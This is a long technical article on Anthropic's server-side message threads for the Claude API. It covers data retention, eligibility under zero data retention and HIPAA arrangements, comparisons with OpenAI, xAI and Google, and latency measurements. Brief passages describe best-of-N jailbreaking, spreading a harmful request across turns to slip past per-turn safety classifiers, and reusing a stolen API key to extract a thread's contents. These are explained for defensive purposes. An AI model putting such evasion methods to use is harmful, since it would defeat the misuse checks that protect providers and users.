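A thread expires after five idle minutes, and the client can no longer continue it. Anthropic promises to delete the thread within one hour of its last use, so the server may keep the conversation for up to 55 minutes after it expires. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap, but many systems delete expired data in batches, which would account for it.

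The hour also restarts with each use. Suppose an agent works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and never pauses for more than five minutes. The thread expires at 5:05, and Anthropic deletes it by 6:00. By then, a file that Claude read at 9 a.m. may have been in memory for nine hours.

Longer pauses can leave several copies on the server. In the earlier example, the agent waits twelve minutes for each test run, so the client creates three threads in about 25 minutes. All three could still be in memory when the job ends. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its retention documentation mentions a way for the client to delete a thread early.

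### Zero data retention and HIPAA readiness

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contractual arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses "at rest after the API response is returned". A customer has to request it from the sales team, and Anthropic enables it separately for each organization. If a company with ZDR opens a second organization, that organization has ordinary retention until Anthropic enables ZDR there.

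HIPAA readiness is for customers who handle patient data protected by HIPAA, a US law. The customer signs a business associate agreement (BAA) with Anthropic, which then applies safeguards such as access controls and audit logs but may still store the data. Under both arrangements, Anthropic can keep what the law requires, and it can keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flag them.

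The Messages API is eligible for both arrangements, but each feature has to qualify separately. Anthropic's own table confirms what Cornelißen reported, that message threads qualify for neither:

| Feature | What Anthropic holds after the response | For how long | ZDR | HIPAA readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt caching | Keys, values and hashes, in memory | Five minutes or an hour after last use | Yes | Yes |
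| Structured outputs | The JSON schema for the answer's format | Up to 24 hours after last use | Yes, qualified | Yes |
| Message threads | The conversation, system prompt and tools, in memory | Up to an hour after last use | No | No |
| Batch processing | Jobs that the customer submits together | 29 days | No | No |
| Files API | Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | No | No |

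The API enforces the two arrangements differently. If a HIPAA-ready organization sends a request with a `thread` field, the API rejects it with a 400 error. For ZDR, Anthropic's documentation stated in late November that the API did not block ineligible features, and that customers who used one were choosing to put that data outside the arrangement. By early December, Anthropic had changed the entry for threads to say that the API blocks "some requests" that include `thread`, with the error `thread_unsupported_request`, but not which ones. Anthropic also warns customers there not to rely on the API to block ineligible features.

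### Whether an hour in memory counts as retention

Anthropic lists threads as ineligible for its ZDR arrangement, but this doesn't obviously follow from its definition of ZDR.

The argument that a thread isn't retention depends on the phrase "at rest", which usually refers to data on a disk or other durable storage. A thread is never written to such storage. Prompt caching also keeps data in memory, for up to an hour, and Anthropic considers it fully eligible.

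On the other hand, Anthropic also promises under ZDR that storage ends once the API has returned its response, and a thread exists to keep the conversation after that. The table suggests that Anthropic cares more about what it stores than how long it stores it. A JSON schema can stay for a day because it isn't a prompt or an answer (though a customer could put sensitive information in one), whereas a thread contains the customer's prompts and Claude's answers in full.

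Caching and threads differ less than they appear to in the table. In a standard language model, a token's key and value in the first layer depend only on that token and perhaps its position. Someone with both the cache and the model could compute these keys and values for every token in the vocabulary, match them against the cache, and recover the text. A cache can therefore hold much the same information as a thread in a less readable form, although few people would have the access needed to recover it.

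Retention still seems the better word for what a thread does, because the server holds readable text when no request needs it. But the definition in a customer's own obligations may differ from Anthropic's. Cornelißen advises ZDR customers to check, before they turn threads on, whether holding text in memory for an hour fits their contract and their data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

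### Who could read a thread

The technical risk is smaller than the contractual one. Claude can't answer without the conversation, so the servers have it in memory during every request, with or without a thread. If a session has 200 turns, and in each turn Claude works for 20 seconds and the client's tools run for 10, the session lasts 100 minutes. Without a thread, the servers need the conversation for about 67 of those minutes. With a thread, they hold it for all 100, and possibly for another hour.

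Encryption protects the thread from someone who obtains the contents of memory without the key. It does little against someone who controls the service, because the server must decrypt the conversation at every turn. Anthropic's retention documentation doesn't specify which employees, if any, could read a thread. An intruder in Anthropic's systems could find at most the threads from the past hour and those still in use, whereas ordinary retention could expose a month of conversations.

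A stolen API key may be a more realistic danger. A thief who also had the ID of the latest response, perhaps from a log file, might be able to continue the thread and ask Claude to repeat what it had read. The thread expires after five idle minutes, which limits the attack, but each successful request would restart the five minutes. Without threads, the key alone wouldn't let the thief continue an earlier conversation this way.

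If a company has told its clients that its AI provider stores nothing, using even one thread may break that promise, whether or not anyone reads the data.

### The 30-day rule for Mythos-class models

Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, whether or not the client uses a thread. These "Covered Models" are Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and their predecessors back to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies on every platform that offers these models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

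Anthropic's reason for retaining data is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Each may look harmless alone, so Anthropic wants to analyze them together.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If the safety systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes conversations after 30 days unless it has flagged them or must keep them by law.

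This copy is separate from a thread, and a client can't use it to continue a conversation. So turning threads off does little for privacy on Fable 5.2.

Anthropic has made exceptions, expressly authorizing some organizations to use Covered Models under ZDR. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that the company had also introduced an alternative. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), prompts and responses go to cloud storage that the customer controls and encrypts with its own keys. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that automated systems check them there for misuse across requests, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read them.

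For customers with either exception, using a thread affects what Anthropic stores, even on Fable 5.2. Their arrangement keeps conversations out of Anthropic's storage, but a thread would keep the conversation on its servers for up to an hour. Threads aren't eligible under EFS either.

### A hospital contractor

Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* gives two ways to cover API use by a contractor whose agent works through a hospital's patient records. The contractor can use either a HIPAA-ready organization with standard retention or a regular organization with zero data retention (ZDR).

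In the HIPAA-ready organization, the agent has to send the full conversation at every turn because the API rejects threads. Prompt caching still works, so this needn't raise the bill. But the Files API and server-side compaction, which could also make the requests smaller, aren't eligible either. An agent that works from screenshots may therefore exceed the request-size limit unless the client removes some screenshots.

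The contractor can use Fable 5.2 there, and Anthropic will then keep the patient data for 30 days. The same arrangement rules out threads, even though they hold data for only an hour. This is probably because threads are in beta, and the BAA generally excludes beta features unless Anthropic lists them as eligible. If so, threads could become available to HIPAA-ready customers later without any change in how they store data. Ending the beta wouldn't make threads available under ZDR, because the obstacle there is the storage itself.

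The contractor could make a mistake more easily with ZDR than with HIPAA readiness, because the API may accept a thread containing patient data even though the BAA doesn't cover it. Anthropic warns that a successful request isn't proof of coverage, so the contractor should make sure its code never sends the `thread` field.

### A company with ZDR that uses Claude Opus 5.5

Opus 5.5 isn't a Covered Model, so Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses from this company's ordinary requests, apart from the legal and safety exceptions. If a developer adds the `thread` field and the API accepts it, that conversation falls outside the ZDR arrangement, but the company's other requests remain under it.

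A company that wants the speed of threads for less sensitive work can switch a separate workspace to 30-day retention, which the Console allows for any workspace except the default one. Threads should work normally there, but everything else in that workspace also loses ZDR. The switch would also give the company access to Fable 5.2.

The company's programmers may also use Claude Code, where threads are on by default for "most" users. Anthropic doesn't state in its announcement or retention documentation whether this default excludes organizations with ZDR, but there are signs that it does. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* says that for Claude Code on the Claude Enterprise plan, Anthropic's servers disable features that require storing prompts or responses, whatever the program on the user's machine displays. That would cover threads if Anthropic counts memory as storage here. Claude Code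 with an API key falls under the API's own ZDR arrangement, under which the API blocks only some thread requests.

Developers also lose ZDR coverage if they sign in to Claude Code with a personal account. Anthropic provides managed settings that restrict their logins to the company's organization.

### An individual Claude Code user

Claude Code users on Pro or Max plans probably have threads already, but threads hardly affect how long Anthropic keeps their data. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a retention period of 30 days for users who don't allow training on their data and five years for those who do. Anthropic describes the five-year copies as de-identified. A thread adds only an hour in memory, so the training setting, which users can change at any time, makes far more difference.

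Claude Code also saves its transcripts on the user's own computer for 30 days by default. They are in plain text, so anyone with access to the unlocked computer could read them. The user can shorten the 30-day period with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting, but can't resume a session once its transcript is deleted.

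## How OpenAI, xAI and Google keep conversations on their servers

OpenAI has let developers keep conversations on its servers since November 2023, three years before Anthropic introduced message threads. It has offered four designs, and xAI and Google have their own. The designs differ in where the server holds the conversation, how long the conversation lasts, whether it survives a lost network connection, and whether the design works without durable storage.

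### Threads in the Assistants API

OpenAI's first design, the Assistants API, also used the word "thread". An assistant combined a model, instructions and tools, and a thread was a list of messages on OpenAI's servers. To get an answer, the client added a message to the thread, started a "run", checked repeatedly whether it had finished, and then fetched the newest message. The sample chat program in OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* checks once a second, so an answer takes at least four requests and can be ready for up to a second before the client detects it. The design saved developers from managing the history, but it was poorly suited to agents that need hundreds of quick turns.

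OpenAI shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026.

### Stored responses and Conversations

The Responses API, which OpenAI launched in March 2025, needs only one request per answer. The client can send the whole history, or send only the new input with the ID of the last response in `previous_response_id`. Anthropic's continue request is similar, but OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default, so a client can resume a conversation days later. As with message threads, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

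A developer can turn off saving by setting `store` to false. Over ordinary HTTP, the client then has to resend the history with the next request, including the model's reasoning, which OpenAI returns in encrypted form.

OpenAI later added Conversations, which are stored objects with permanent IDs. A conversation can hold tool calls and tool outputs as well as messages, and a program can return to it from another session or device. The 30-day limit doesn't apply to conversations, and a developer could easily miss that attaching a response to one also exempts the response's contents.

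In *New*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, an early user of Conversations complained that the API had no method for listing conversations. An application that lost a conversation's ID would then have trouble finding the conversation to delete it. *"Conversations" issue with "store": false* reports that turning off storage for a response also kept the latest messages out of the conversation, without an error. These are individual complaints, and OpenAI may have fixed both problems since.

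### OpenAI's WebSocket mode

A WebSocket is a network connection that stays open, so either side can send data at any time. OpenAI had added a WebSocket mode to the Responses API by 24 February 2026, when *How to Use OpenAI WebSocket Mode API ?* (Innocent, 2026) described it.

According to OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets*, an earlier prototype treated an agent's whole job as one long response. When the model called a tool, the server paused until the client returned the result, then added it to the context and let the model continue. This avoided repeated work on the server, but developers would have had to learn a more complicated interface. The version OpenAI released went back to separate responses linked by `previous_response_id`.

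For the agent that fixes auth.ts, it would work like this:

1. The client opens a connection and sends a `response.create` event with the instructions, the tools and the user's request.
2. The model asks to run the tests. The server keeps the conversation so far in memory that belongs to this connection.
3. The client runs the tests and sends another `response.create` event with the output and the ID of the previous response.
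4. The server finds the conversation in the connection's memory and passes it to the model with the new output.

In OpenAI's examples, the client resends the tool definitions every turn, whereas Anthropic's API rejects a continue request that includes them. Resending them makes OpenAI's requests somewhat larger but presumably lets the client change the tools during a job.

At first, a connection could handle only one response at a time, so an agent with three helpers working in parallel needed several connections. According to OpenAI's current guide, *WebSocket mode*, one connection can run up to 16 responses at once and queues any beyond that. The client sorts requests into "lanes" by giving each request a `stream_id`. Requests in the same lane run in order, and different lanes can run in parallel. A connection can have 32 named lanes and one unnamed default lane.

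The guide also confirms that a client can branch a conversation, which remains an open question for message threads. For example, a client can try two fixes for the same bug by continuing from the same response in two lanes. If OpenAI isn't storing the responses, the server keeps only the latest response in each lane. If the original lane moves on while the new branch is still queued, the server may discard the response the branch continues from, causing the branch to fail. OpenAI therefore tells clients to wait until the new lane reports `response.in_progress` before continuing the old one.

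Server-side compaction works inside the chain too, so the client carries on afterwards with the latest ID and only new input.

A connection lasts at most 60 minutes, and when it closes the server loses the cached state for every lane. If OpenAI has stored the responses, the client can still continue from an old ID, though more slowly. Otherwise the client gets a `previous_response_not_found` error and has to resend everything. OpenAI considers WebSocket mode compatible with ZDR because the cached state is never written to disk, while Anthropic excludes message threads from ZDR even though it holds them only in memory.

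### xAI and Google

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, follows OpenAI's design closely. According to xAI's *Comparison with Chat Completions API*, its own Responses API stores responses for 30 days and continues them by `previous_response_id`. It replaces an older, stateless API that xAI has deprecated. Developers can turn storage off with `store: false`, as they can at OpenAI.

xAI also has a WebSocket mode that keeps recent responses in a cache for each connection and works with ZDR. Even the error codes match OpenAI's. The main difference is that xAI closes a connection after 25 minutes.

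Google introduced its Interactions API for the Gemini models in public beta in December 2025. The client continues a conversation by sending `previous_interaction_id` over ordinary HTTP. At launch, the client also had to resend the system instruction and tools at each turn. Google stored interactions by default for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier. A developer could turn storage off for an interaction, but could not then continue from it by its ID. Google may have changed these terms since.

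### Where message threads fit

The table compares the designs, using the launch terms for Google:

| Design | Where the server holds the conversation | How long | Survives a dropped connection | Works without durable storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Assistants threads | Durable storage | Unavailable since 26 August 2026 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, stored responses | Durable storage | 30 days by default | Yes | No |
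| OpenAI, Conversations | Durable storage | No 30-day limit | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, WebSocket mode | Memory of one connection | Up to 60 minutes | Only if responses are also stored | Yes |
| xAI, stored responses | Durable storage | 30 days | Yes | No |
| xAI, WebSocket mode | Memory of one connection | Up to 25 minutes | Only if responses are also stored | Yes |
| Google, Interactions | Durable storage | 55 days (paid) or 1 day (free) | Yes | No |
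| Anthropic, message threads | Memory | Five minutes after last use | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's design is the only one here that combines ordinary HTTP requests with memory alone. The client's copy remains the authoritative one.

HTTP suits programs that can't keep a connection open. Some cloud services, for instance, start a small program for each event and stop it when the work is done. Such a program would lose a WebSocket when it stopped, but it could continue a message thread if it saved the last ID somewhere. A laptop that switches from Wi-Fi to a phone's network would also lose a WebSocket, but it could send the next request in a message thread over the new network.

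The disadvantage of using separate HTTP requests probably falls on Anthropic. Messages on one WebSocket normally reach the same server, which already has the conversation. With separate requests, the provider has to send each one to a machine that holds the thread, or fetch the thread from elsewhere. Anthropic didn't describe in its announcement how it does this.

How the agent works determines which design needs fewer full uploads. In the earlier example with twelve-minute test runs, a message thread needs three full uploads, while an OpenAI WebSocket needs one if nothing closes the connection early. xAI's 25-minute limit would barely cover the two test runs.

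If an agent works for eight hours without pausing for more than five minutes, a message thread might need only one full upload. Without stored responses, OpenAI's 60-minute limit means at least eight connections, each starting with a full upload, and xAI's limit means at least 20. That is still very few uploads if the agent takes hundreds of turns.

### Dependence on one provider

The end of the Assistants API shows the danger of leaving the only copy of a conversation with a provider. The call that retrieved messages from a thread no longer works, so OpenAI now tells developers to restore old conversations from messages their own applications have stored. Before the shutdown, OpenAI published sample code for moving threads to Conversations but said it would not provide an automated tool. Developers who neither moved their threads nor kept a copy can no longer get the messages through the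 API.

In its migration guide, OpenAI recommends replacing assistants with reusable "prompts", but also warns that it is deprecating prompts. Developers who followed this advice may therefore have to migrate again.

The providers' interfaces are becoming more alike. xAI keeps a `metadata` field that it doesn't support, purely for compatibility, and another field for compatibility with Open Responses, a shared specification based on OpenAI's API. This makes it easier to move a program from one provider to another, but the stored conversation doesn't move with it, because xAI can't access a response stored at OpenAI.

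A better safeguard is for the developer to keep a complete copy, which message threads already require. Most of this objection therefore doesn't apply to threads, although developers who adopt them still have to write some code that works only with Anthropic's API.

Even with a full copy of the conversation, a developer who switches providers can take only the messages and tool results, not the model's reasoning. This is also true without threads, so it isn't a reason to avoid them.

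### Logging and replay

When a client resends the whole conversation, each request is a complete record of what the model was given. If an agent deletes the wrong file at turn 150, a developer can open that request, change a sentence in the instructions and send it again. With a thread, request 150 may contain only a tool result. To reconstruct Claude's input, the developer needs the create request, every continue request since, and all of Claude's responses.

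A log of a thread is also more fragile, because one missing entry prevents the developer from fully reconstructing any later turn. In a log of full requests, a missing entry affects only its own turn.

OpenAI's stored responses partly solve the problem of logging, because developers can look them up in a dashboard or retrieve them through the API. Anthropic's announcement mentions no way to read a thread back, and the thread would be gone after an hour anyway, so the client has to keep its own record.

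That needn't be difficult, and it can save a lot of space. In the earlier 200-turn example, saving every full request takes about 153 MB, while saving only the new content takes 1.5 MB. The client could also save its full copy every 50 turns, which would bring the total to about 5 MB and limit the damage from a missing entry. I expect most developers would prefer this to storing the same files hundreds of times.

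### Gateways

Many companies send their requests through a gateway, a program between their applications and the model providers. A gateway can log requests, block sensitive material, track spending, and switch to another provider when one fails. When an application uses a thread, the gateway receives the full conversation once and then only fragments.

This hardly matters for simple filters, because every piece of text still passes through the gateway at least once. A filter for credit card numbers can catch one in the request that first contains it. Filtering for combinations is harder. If a patient's name appears at turn 3 and a diagnosis at turn 40, the gateway has to store the name to detect that the conversation contains both.

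Switching providers is a bigger problem. If Anthropic's API fails at turn 40 and the gateway has only the latest tool result, it can't pass the conversation to another provider. Spreading requests over several accounts could also fail, because a thread created in one account probably isn't available in another.

The reply is that a gateway can keep its own copy of the conversation, or send all the turns of a thread to the same account and let the client handle any failure. Several gateways have already adapted to OpenAI's WebSocket mode:

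- Vercel's AI Gateway added it on 27 July 2026, as Dawkins and Zheng (2026), in *WebSocket support for OpenAI Responses API live on AI Gateway*, announced. Vercel offers it only for OpenAI's text models.
- According to Bifrost's *Responses API over WebSocket*, that gateway runs its usual checks before and after each call to the model.
- LiteLLM's *response api* lists WebSocket support for all providers, but its filters for input and output text don't work on streamed responses. WebSocket mode delivers answers as a stream of events, so those filters may not cover it.

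These examples show that gateways can carry incremental requests, but not that their filters account for the earlier conversation. Message threads have the same problem, because a gateway receives only fragments of the conversation whether the server keeps it for five minutes or 30 days. A company that relies on such filters should test them with a continue request. If the gateway can't handle continue requests properly, the simplest solution is to leave threads off.

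### Recovery when state is lost

Stored conversations can go missing before they are due to expire. In *Stateful Responses API chain IDs not persisting for follow-up requests*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reported that follow-up requests failed consistently after 30 to 60 seconds of inactivity, even with storage turned on. This is a single report, and the fault may have been in the developer's own code, but either way a program that relied on 30 days of storage couldn't have continued the conversation.

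OpenAI's WebSocket mode can also lose state when a request to continue a lane fails with a 4xx or 5xx error, because the server drops the response that the request referred to from the connection's cache. One badly formed tool result can therefore force a client without stored responses to upload the whole conversation again. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Cornelißen describes what happens to a message thread when a continue request fails.

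In all these designs, a client that keeps its own copy of the conversation can recover by starting a new chain with the full history, but how often it has to do this varies. A program that uses 30-day storage may run for months without needing its recovery code, so a mistake in that code can go unnoticed until a conversation is lost. A message thread expires whenever the user takes a long enough break, so a developer is likely to find the same mistake on the first day of testing.

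## Which delays before the first token a thread can remove

A message thread speeds up a turn by letting the client and the server skip work on the unchanged part of the conversation. That work causes only some of the wait for Claude's first token.

### The parts of the wait

Time to first token (TTFT) is roughly a sum of seven delays:

TTFT = upload + checks + tokenization + routing and queueing + cache lookup + prefill + first token

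The server receives the request, validates its format, and may screen it for misuse. It then converts the text into tokens, sends the request to a machine that runs the model, and looks in the cache for a stored beginning of the prompt. In prefill, the model processes whatever part of the prompt isn't cached. Servers may overlap or reorder some of these steps, so adding up their times only approximates the delay before the first token.

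Let H be the number of tokens in the history and d the number of new ones:

| Part | Grows without a thread with | Grows with a thread with | Basis for the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | H + d | d | Stated by Anthropic |
| Validation | H + d | d | Stated by Anthropic |
| Safety checks | H + d | d, if they can skip old input | Inferred |
| Tokenization | H + d | d | Stated by Anthropic |
| Routing and queueing | Mostly server load | Mostly server load | Inferred, if there is any |
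| Cache lookup | H | H | No clear saving |
| Prefill, history cached | d, and slightly H | The same | No saving |
| Prefill, history not cached | H + d | The same | No saving |
| First token | Hardly either | The same | No saving |

The "stated" entries are based on the sentence from Anthropic's documentation that Digital Matters quotes. That sentence implies that a thread avoids repeated upload, validation and tokenization, but Anthropic doesn't say how long any of the three steps takes.

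If u, v and k are the seconds per token that upload, checks and tokenization take, a thread saves about

H × (u + v + k).

The saving is proportional to the length of the history and is the same whether or not the history is cached. But an uncached history adds so much prefill time that the user may not notice the saving.

### Why tokenization takes time

Tokenization used to be too quick to matter, but prompt caching changed that because common serving programs need the tokens to search the cache. These programs therefore tokenize the whole conversation at every turn, even if the model has already processed nearly all of it, as Chung, Jia and colleagues explain in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026).

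*Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. With a 130,000-token prompt and an empty cache, tokenization took 2% of the median time to first token. When most of the prompt was cached, it took 67%. *Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) reports a similar result in SGLang, another such program. On a turn with 100,000 cached tokens, the first token took 145 milliseconds, and the tokenizer was running for 93 to 99 of those.

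New text can change the tokens just before it, so the server can't just tokenize the new text and add it to the old tokens. If a request ends in "pipe" and the next one adds "line", the tokenizer may produce a single token for "pipeline". Zhang and Cao's program keeps the tokens from the previous turn, re-encodes the new text with a short stretch before it, and checks where the old tokens stop changing. This cuts the time from 93–99 milliseconds to about 2.

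A message thread should make such reuse easier because it grows by whole messages. NVIDIA's Dynamo, another serving program, already reuses tokens up to the end of a completed chat turn. Such reuse also needs little storage, about one megabyte per 100,000 tokens by Zhang and Cao's estimate.

These percentages may not apply to Claude. They come from fairly small open models and a slow tokenizer, the Hugging Face library, which processes 3 to 4 MB of text per second on one processor core. The fast encoder that Zhang and Cao used processes 54 to 132 MB per second on text it can handle directly. The 2.5 MB conversation in the earlier example would take 0.6 to 0.8 seconds with the Hugging Face library and 0.02 to 0.05 seconds with the fast encoder. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the speed of its tokenizer, so this part of the saving could be large or negligible.

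A provider can also avoid repeated tokenization without threads. Zhang and Cao's program can recognize a continuing conversation from its content, even when the client resends everything. The upload is the only step in the table that can't get shorter unless the client sends less.

Less tokenization can also shorten the queue, because one long job delays the requests behind it. When agents sent 24 turns per second in Zhang and Cao's test, incremental tokenization cut the 99th percentile of TTFT from 995 to 105 milliseconds. If Anthropic's servers have a similar bottleneck, threads could speed up requests from customers who don't use them.

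### What OpenAI's cached state skips

OpenAI has published more about the equivalent steps in its own system. In WebSocket mode, the server keeps the conversation's tokens in memory as well as the conversation itself. Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, list four savings from this:

- Some safety classifiers and request validators process only the new input.
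- The server adds new tokens to the ones it already has.
- It reuses its earlier work on identifying the model and routing the request.
- Work that follows a response, such as billing, can overlap with the next request.

A thread may remove only some of the delay from safety checks. A user could spread a harmful request over several turns, each harmless by itself, and a classifier that reads only the latest turn would miss it. A provider may therefore want to keep running certain checks on the full conversation, however much of it the client sends.

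Two of these savings, on validation and tokenization, match what Anthropic describes. The others are less certain for message threads. The server has to find the conversation again for each request, which could cancel any saving on routing. Handling billing separately saves time only if the next request would otherwise have waited for it.

OpenAI also began caching tokens for multi-turn responses around November 2025, before it released WebSocket mode. This supports the view that a provider can remove some repeated work without changing how developers send requests. But Yu and Nathan say that OpenAI still processed each request from Codex, its coding agent, as if it were independent, and so repeated other work on the full history.

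### Epoch AI's measurement of long prompts

In 2026, the research group Epoch AI measured how TTFT grows with prompt length. Each prompt began with the same 2,052 cached tokens, followed by a random 16-digit number so that nothing after it could come from the cache. The rest of the prompt was between about 48,000 and 898,000 tokens of text from old books, and a final instruction to reply "OK". Epoch AI turned reasoning off, sent one request at a time over a persistent connection, and shuffled the lengths so that a busy period on the servers wouldn't affect only the long prompts.

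It tested eight lengths on each Claude model. A straight line fitted the results about as well as a curve:

| Model | Requests | Fixed part | Each million tokens adds | At 700,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | 0.5 s | 12.9 s | 9.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 1.6 s | 21.8 s | 16.9 s |

The Sonnet line is more reliable, because the Opus times varied much more and Epoch AI couldn't rule out some curvature in them. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, each added token clearly took longer as prompts grew. Another 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds to a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds to one of a million.

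Waits of 10 or 17 seconds are unlikely for an agent in the middle of a session. Nearly all of each test prompt was new to the server, so the model had to process it from the beginning, whereas an active agent with caching turned on has most of its history stored. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of recorded coding-agent sessions, found that about 96% of prompt tokens came from the cache. Epoch AI also started its timer just before the client sent the request, so the results include the upload and every other delay in the sum.

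The slope still gives a rough estimate of prefill time in a cached session. If each token takes about as long to process at the end of a long prompt as at the start, 2,000 new tokens take 2,000 × 12.9 / 1,000,000 = 0.026 seconds on Sonnet 5 and 0.044 seconds on Opus 5. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because servers process small batches of tokens less efficiently.

### A 4 MB request on two connections

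Suppose an agent has a history of 700,000 tokens, made up of text and two 0.8 MB screenshots, so a full request is about 4 MB. The next turn adds 2,000 tokens, or 7 KB. One user's home connection uploads at 20 megabits per second, and another user's office connection uploads at 500.

Since 4 MB is 32 megabits, the upload takes 1.6 seconds at home and 0.064 seconds in the office. With a thread, it takes under 0.003 seconds on either connection. The other times are partly assumptions:

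- Checking and tokenizing the full history takes 0.2 seconds, and a thread removes all of it. This is an assumed value.
- Prefill takes 0.026 seconds if the history is cached and 9.08 seconds if it isn't, based on the Sonnet 5 slope. That slope includes some upload and tokenization, so it slightly overstates prefill.
- Everything else takes 0.5 seconds, the fixed part of the Sonnet 5 line.
- Loading a cached history takes no time. This is an assumption in favor of caching.

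| Connection | History | TTFT without a thread | TTFT with a thread | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Mbit/s | Cached | 2.33 s | 0.53 s | 1.80 s (77%) |
| 500 Mbit/s | Cached | 0.79 s | 0.53 s | 0.26 s (33%) |
| 20 Mbit/s | Not cached | 11.38 s | 9.58 s | 1.80 s (16%) |
| 500 Mbit/s | Not cached | 9.84 s | 9.58 s | 0.26 s (3%) |

The thread saves the same amount of time with or without caching. On the home connection, that saving is 1.8 seconds, which is most of the wait when the history is cached but less than a sixth of it when the model has to process everything again. A developer who hasn't turned on caching should do that first, since it saves about nine seconds here on either connection.

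The 33% saving in the office looks close to the 35% reduction that Anthropic reports, but it depends heavily on the assumption that checks and tokenization take 0.2 seconds. The saving would be 18% if they took 0.05 seconds and 62% if they took 0.8 seconds.

The office upload will probably also take longer than 0.064 seconds. A connection that has been idle usually sends only about 15 KB at first, waits for confirmation, and then roughly doubles the amount with each round trip. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, 4 MB needs about 0.4 seconds to arrive, however fast the line is. The 7 KB request fits in the first burst. With that round-trip time, the thread saves about 0.6 seconds in the office, or a little over half the wait.

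Most requests are much smaller than 4 MB. In the Claude Code and Codex sessions that Zhang and Cao recorded, the median call added about 1,500 characters to a context of roughly 100,000 tokens. A context of that size is 350 KB, which takes 0.14 seconds to upload from the home connection. A thread would still shorten the upload, but the user might not notice.

The cached rows also apply only if the client caches nearly the whole history. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports that caching the system prompt reduced TTFT by 22.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long agent tasks. If the rest of the conversation isn't cached, it must still be prefilled, and a thread doesn't shorten that step.

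### Loading a cached history

The example leaves out the time it takes to move stored keys and values to the processor that will use them. The keys and values are far larger than the text. Zhang and Cao's comparison implies at least 10 GB for 100,000 tokens, although the size varies by model and Claude's may be much smaller.

Long agent sessions can fill a server's fast memory, so some providers move idle caches to solid-state drives, as *DualPath* (2026) describes. Reading back 10 GB at an assumed 10 GB per second takes one second, more time than a thread saves in the office example. Jaiswal (2026), in *TripleKV*, found that between 45% and 76% of agents' requests had to wait for such a read. His system reduced that share to below 10% by predicting when a tool call will finish and loading the data into main memory beforehand.

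Anthropic says it holds its prompt cache in memory, so its customers may not face delays from reading drives. But the cached data may still have to travel to the right processor, and using a thread doesn't shrink it. At best, the server could start loading the data sooner, because a short request arrives earlier and its ID identifies the conversation immediately. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether the API does this.

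### Where a thread can do little

A thread saves almost no time in a short chat. A conversation of 2,000 tokens is about 7 KB, as small as the continue request in the example. Even the slow tokenizer in Zhang and Cao's tests took only 7 milliseconds for 8,000 tokens.

The saving is also a smaller share of the turn when the answer is long, because a thread doesn't affect how fast Claude writes. According to Yu and Nathan, OpenAI's earlier flagship models produced about 65 tokens per second. At that speed, a 4,000-token answer takes about 62 seconds, and saving 1.8 seconds shortens the turn by 3%. At 1,000 tokens per second, OpenAI's target for a fast coding model, the answer takes 4 seconds and the same saving shortens the turn by 28%. This is why OpenAI's engineers began to worry about overhead when their models got faster.

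Reasoning, like a long answer, can add to the user's wait. A thread shortens only the delay before reasoning starts, so the user may still have to wait for Claude to finish reasoning before any of the answer appears. Developers can't turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's release notes.

When tools are slow, most of a turn's time is spent on the client's side. If each turn includes a four-minute build, saving 1.8 seconds shortens the turn by less than 1%. But the median time between consecutive calls in Zhang and Cao's recordings was 12 seconds, and the same saving would shorten that by 15%.

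After a gap of more than five minutes, the thread has expired and usually the default cache has too, so the home user in the example waits 11.38 seconds. In one *TraceLab* session, ten minutes without user input caused this kind of cache miss. Across the study, the cache supplied 97.5% of the tokens in requests that returned a tool result, but only 84.4% in requests that followed a user message.

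For someone who often takes breaks of ten or twenty minutes, the one-hour cache helps more than a thread. It would cut the home user's wait from 11.38 seconds to 2.33.

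## How large the measured speed gains are

Anthropic has published one measurement of how much time message threads save. It reports that, with threads on by default for most Claude Code users, "requests with 500k to 1M ..."

The figure comes from people's real work, which makes it more relevant than a laboratory test. But the announcement leaves out a lot that a developer would want to know:

- how long the waits were in seconds, before or after
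- how many requests Anthropic measured, over what period and on which models
- whether it compared the same users before and after the change, or users with threads against users without
- what happened to requests under 500,000 tokens
- whether whole tasks finished any sooner

Anthropic's other descriptions don't fill these gaps. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) mention "a lower time to first token" (TTFT) but give no number. In the documentation that Digital Matters quotes, Anthropic writes only that TTFT "stays lower and steadier" as a conversation grows.

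### What the 35% implies

A 35% cut in the wait suggests that the repeated upload and processing a thread removes made up at least 35% of the original wait, but this inference depends on assumptions that nobody can check from the announcement.

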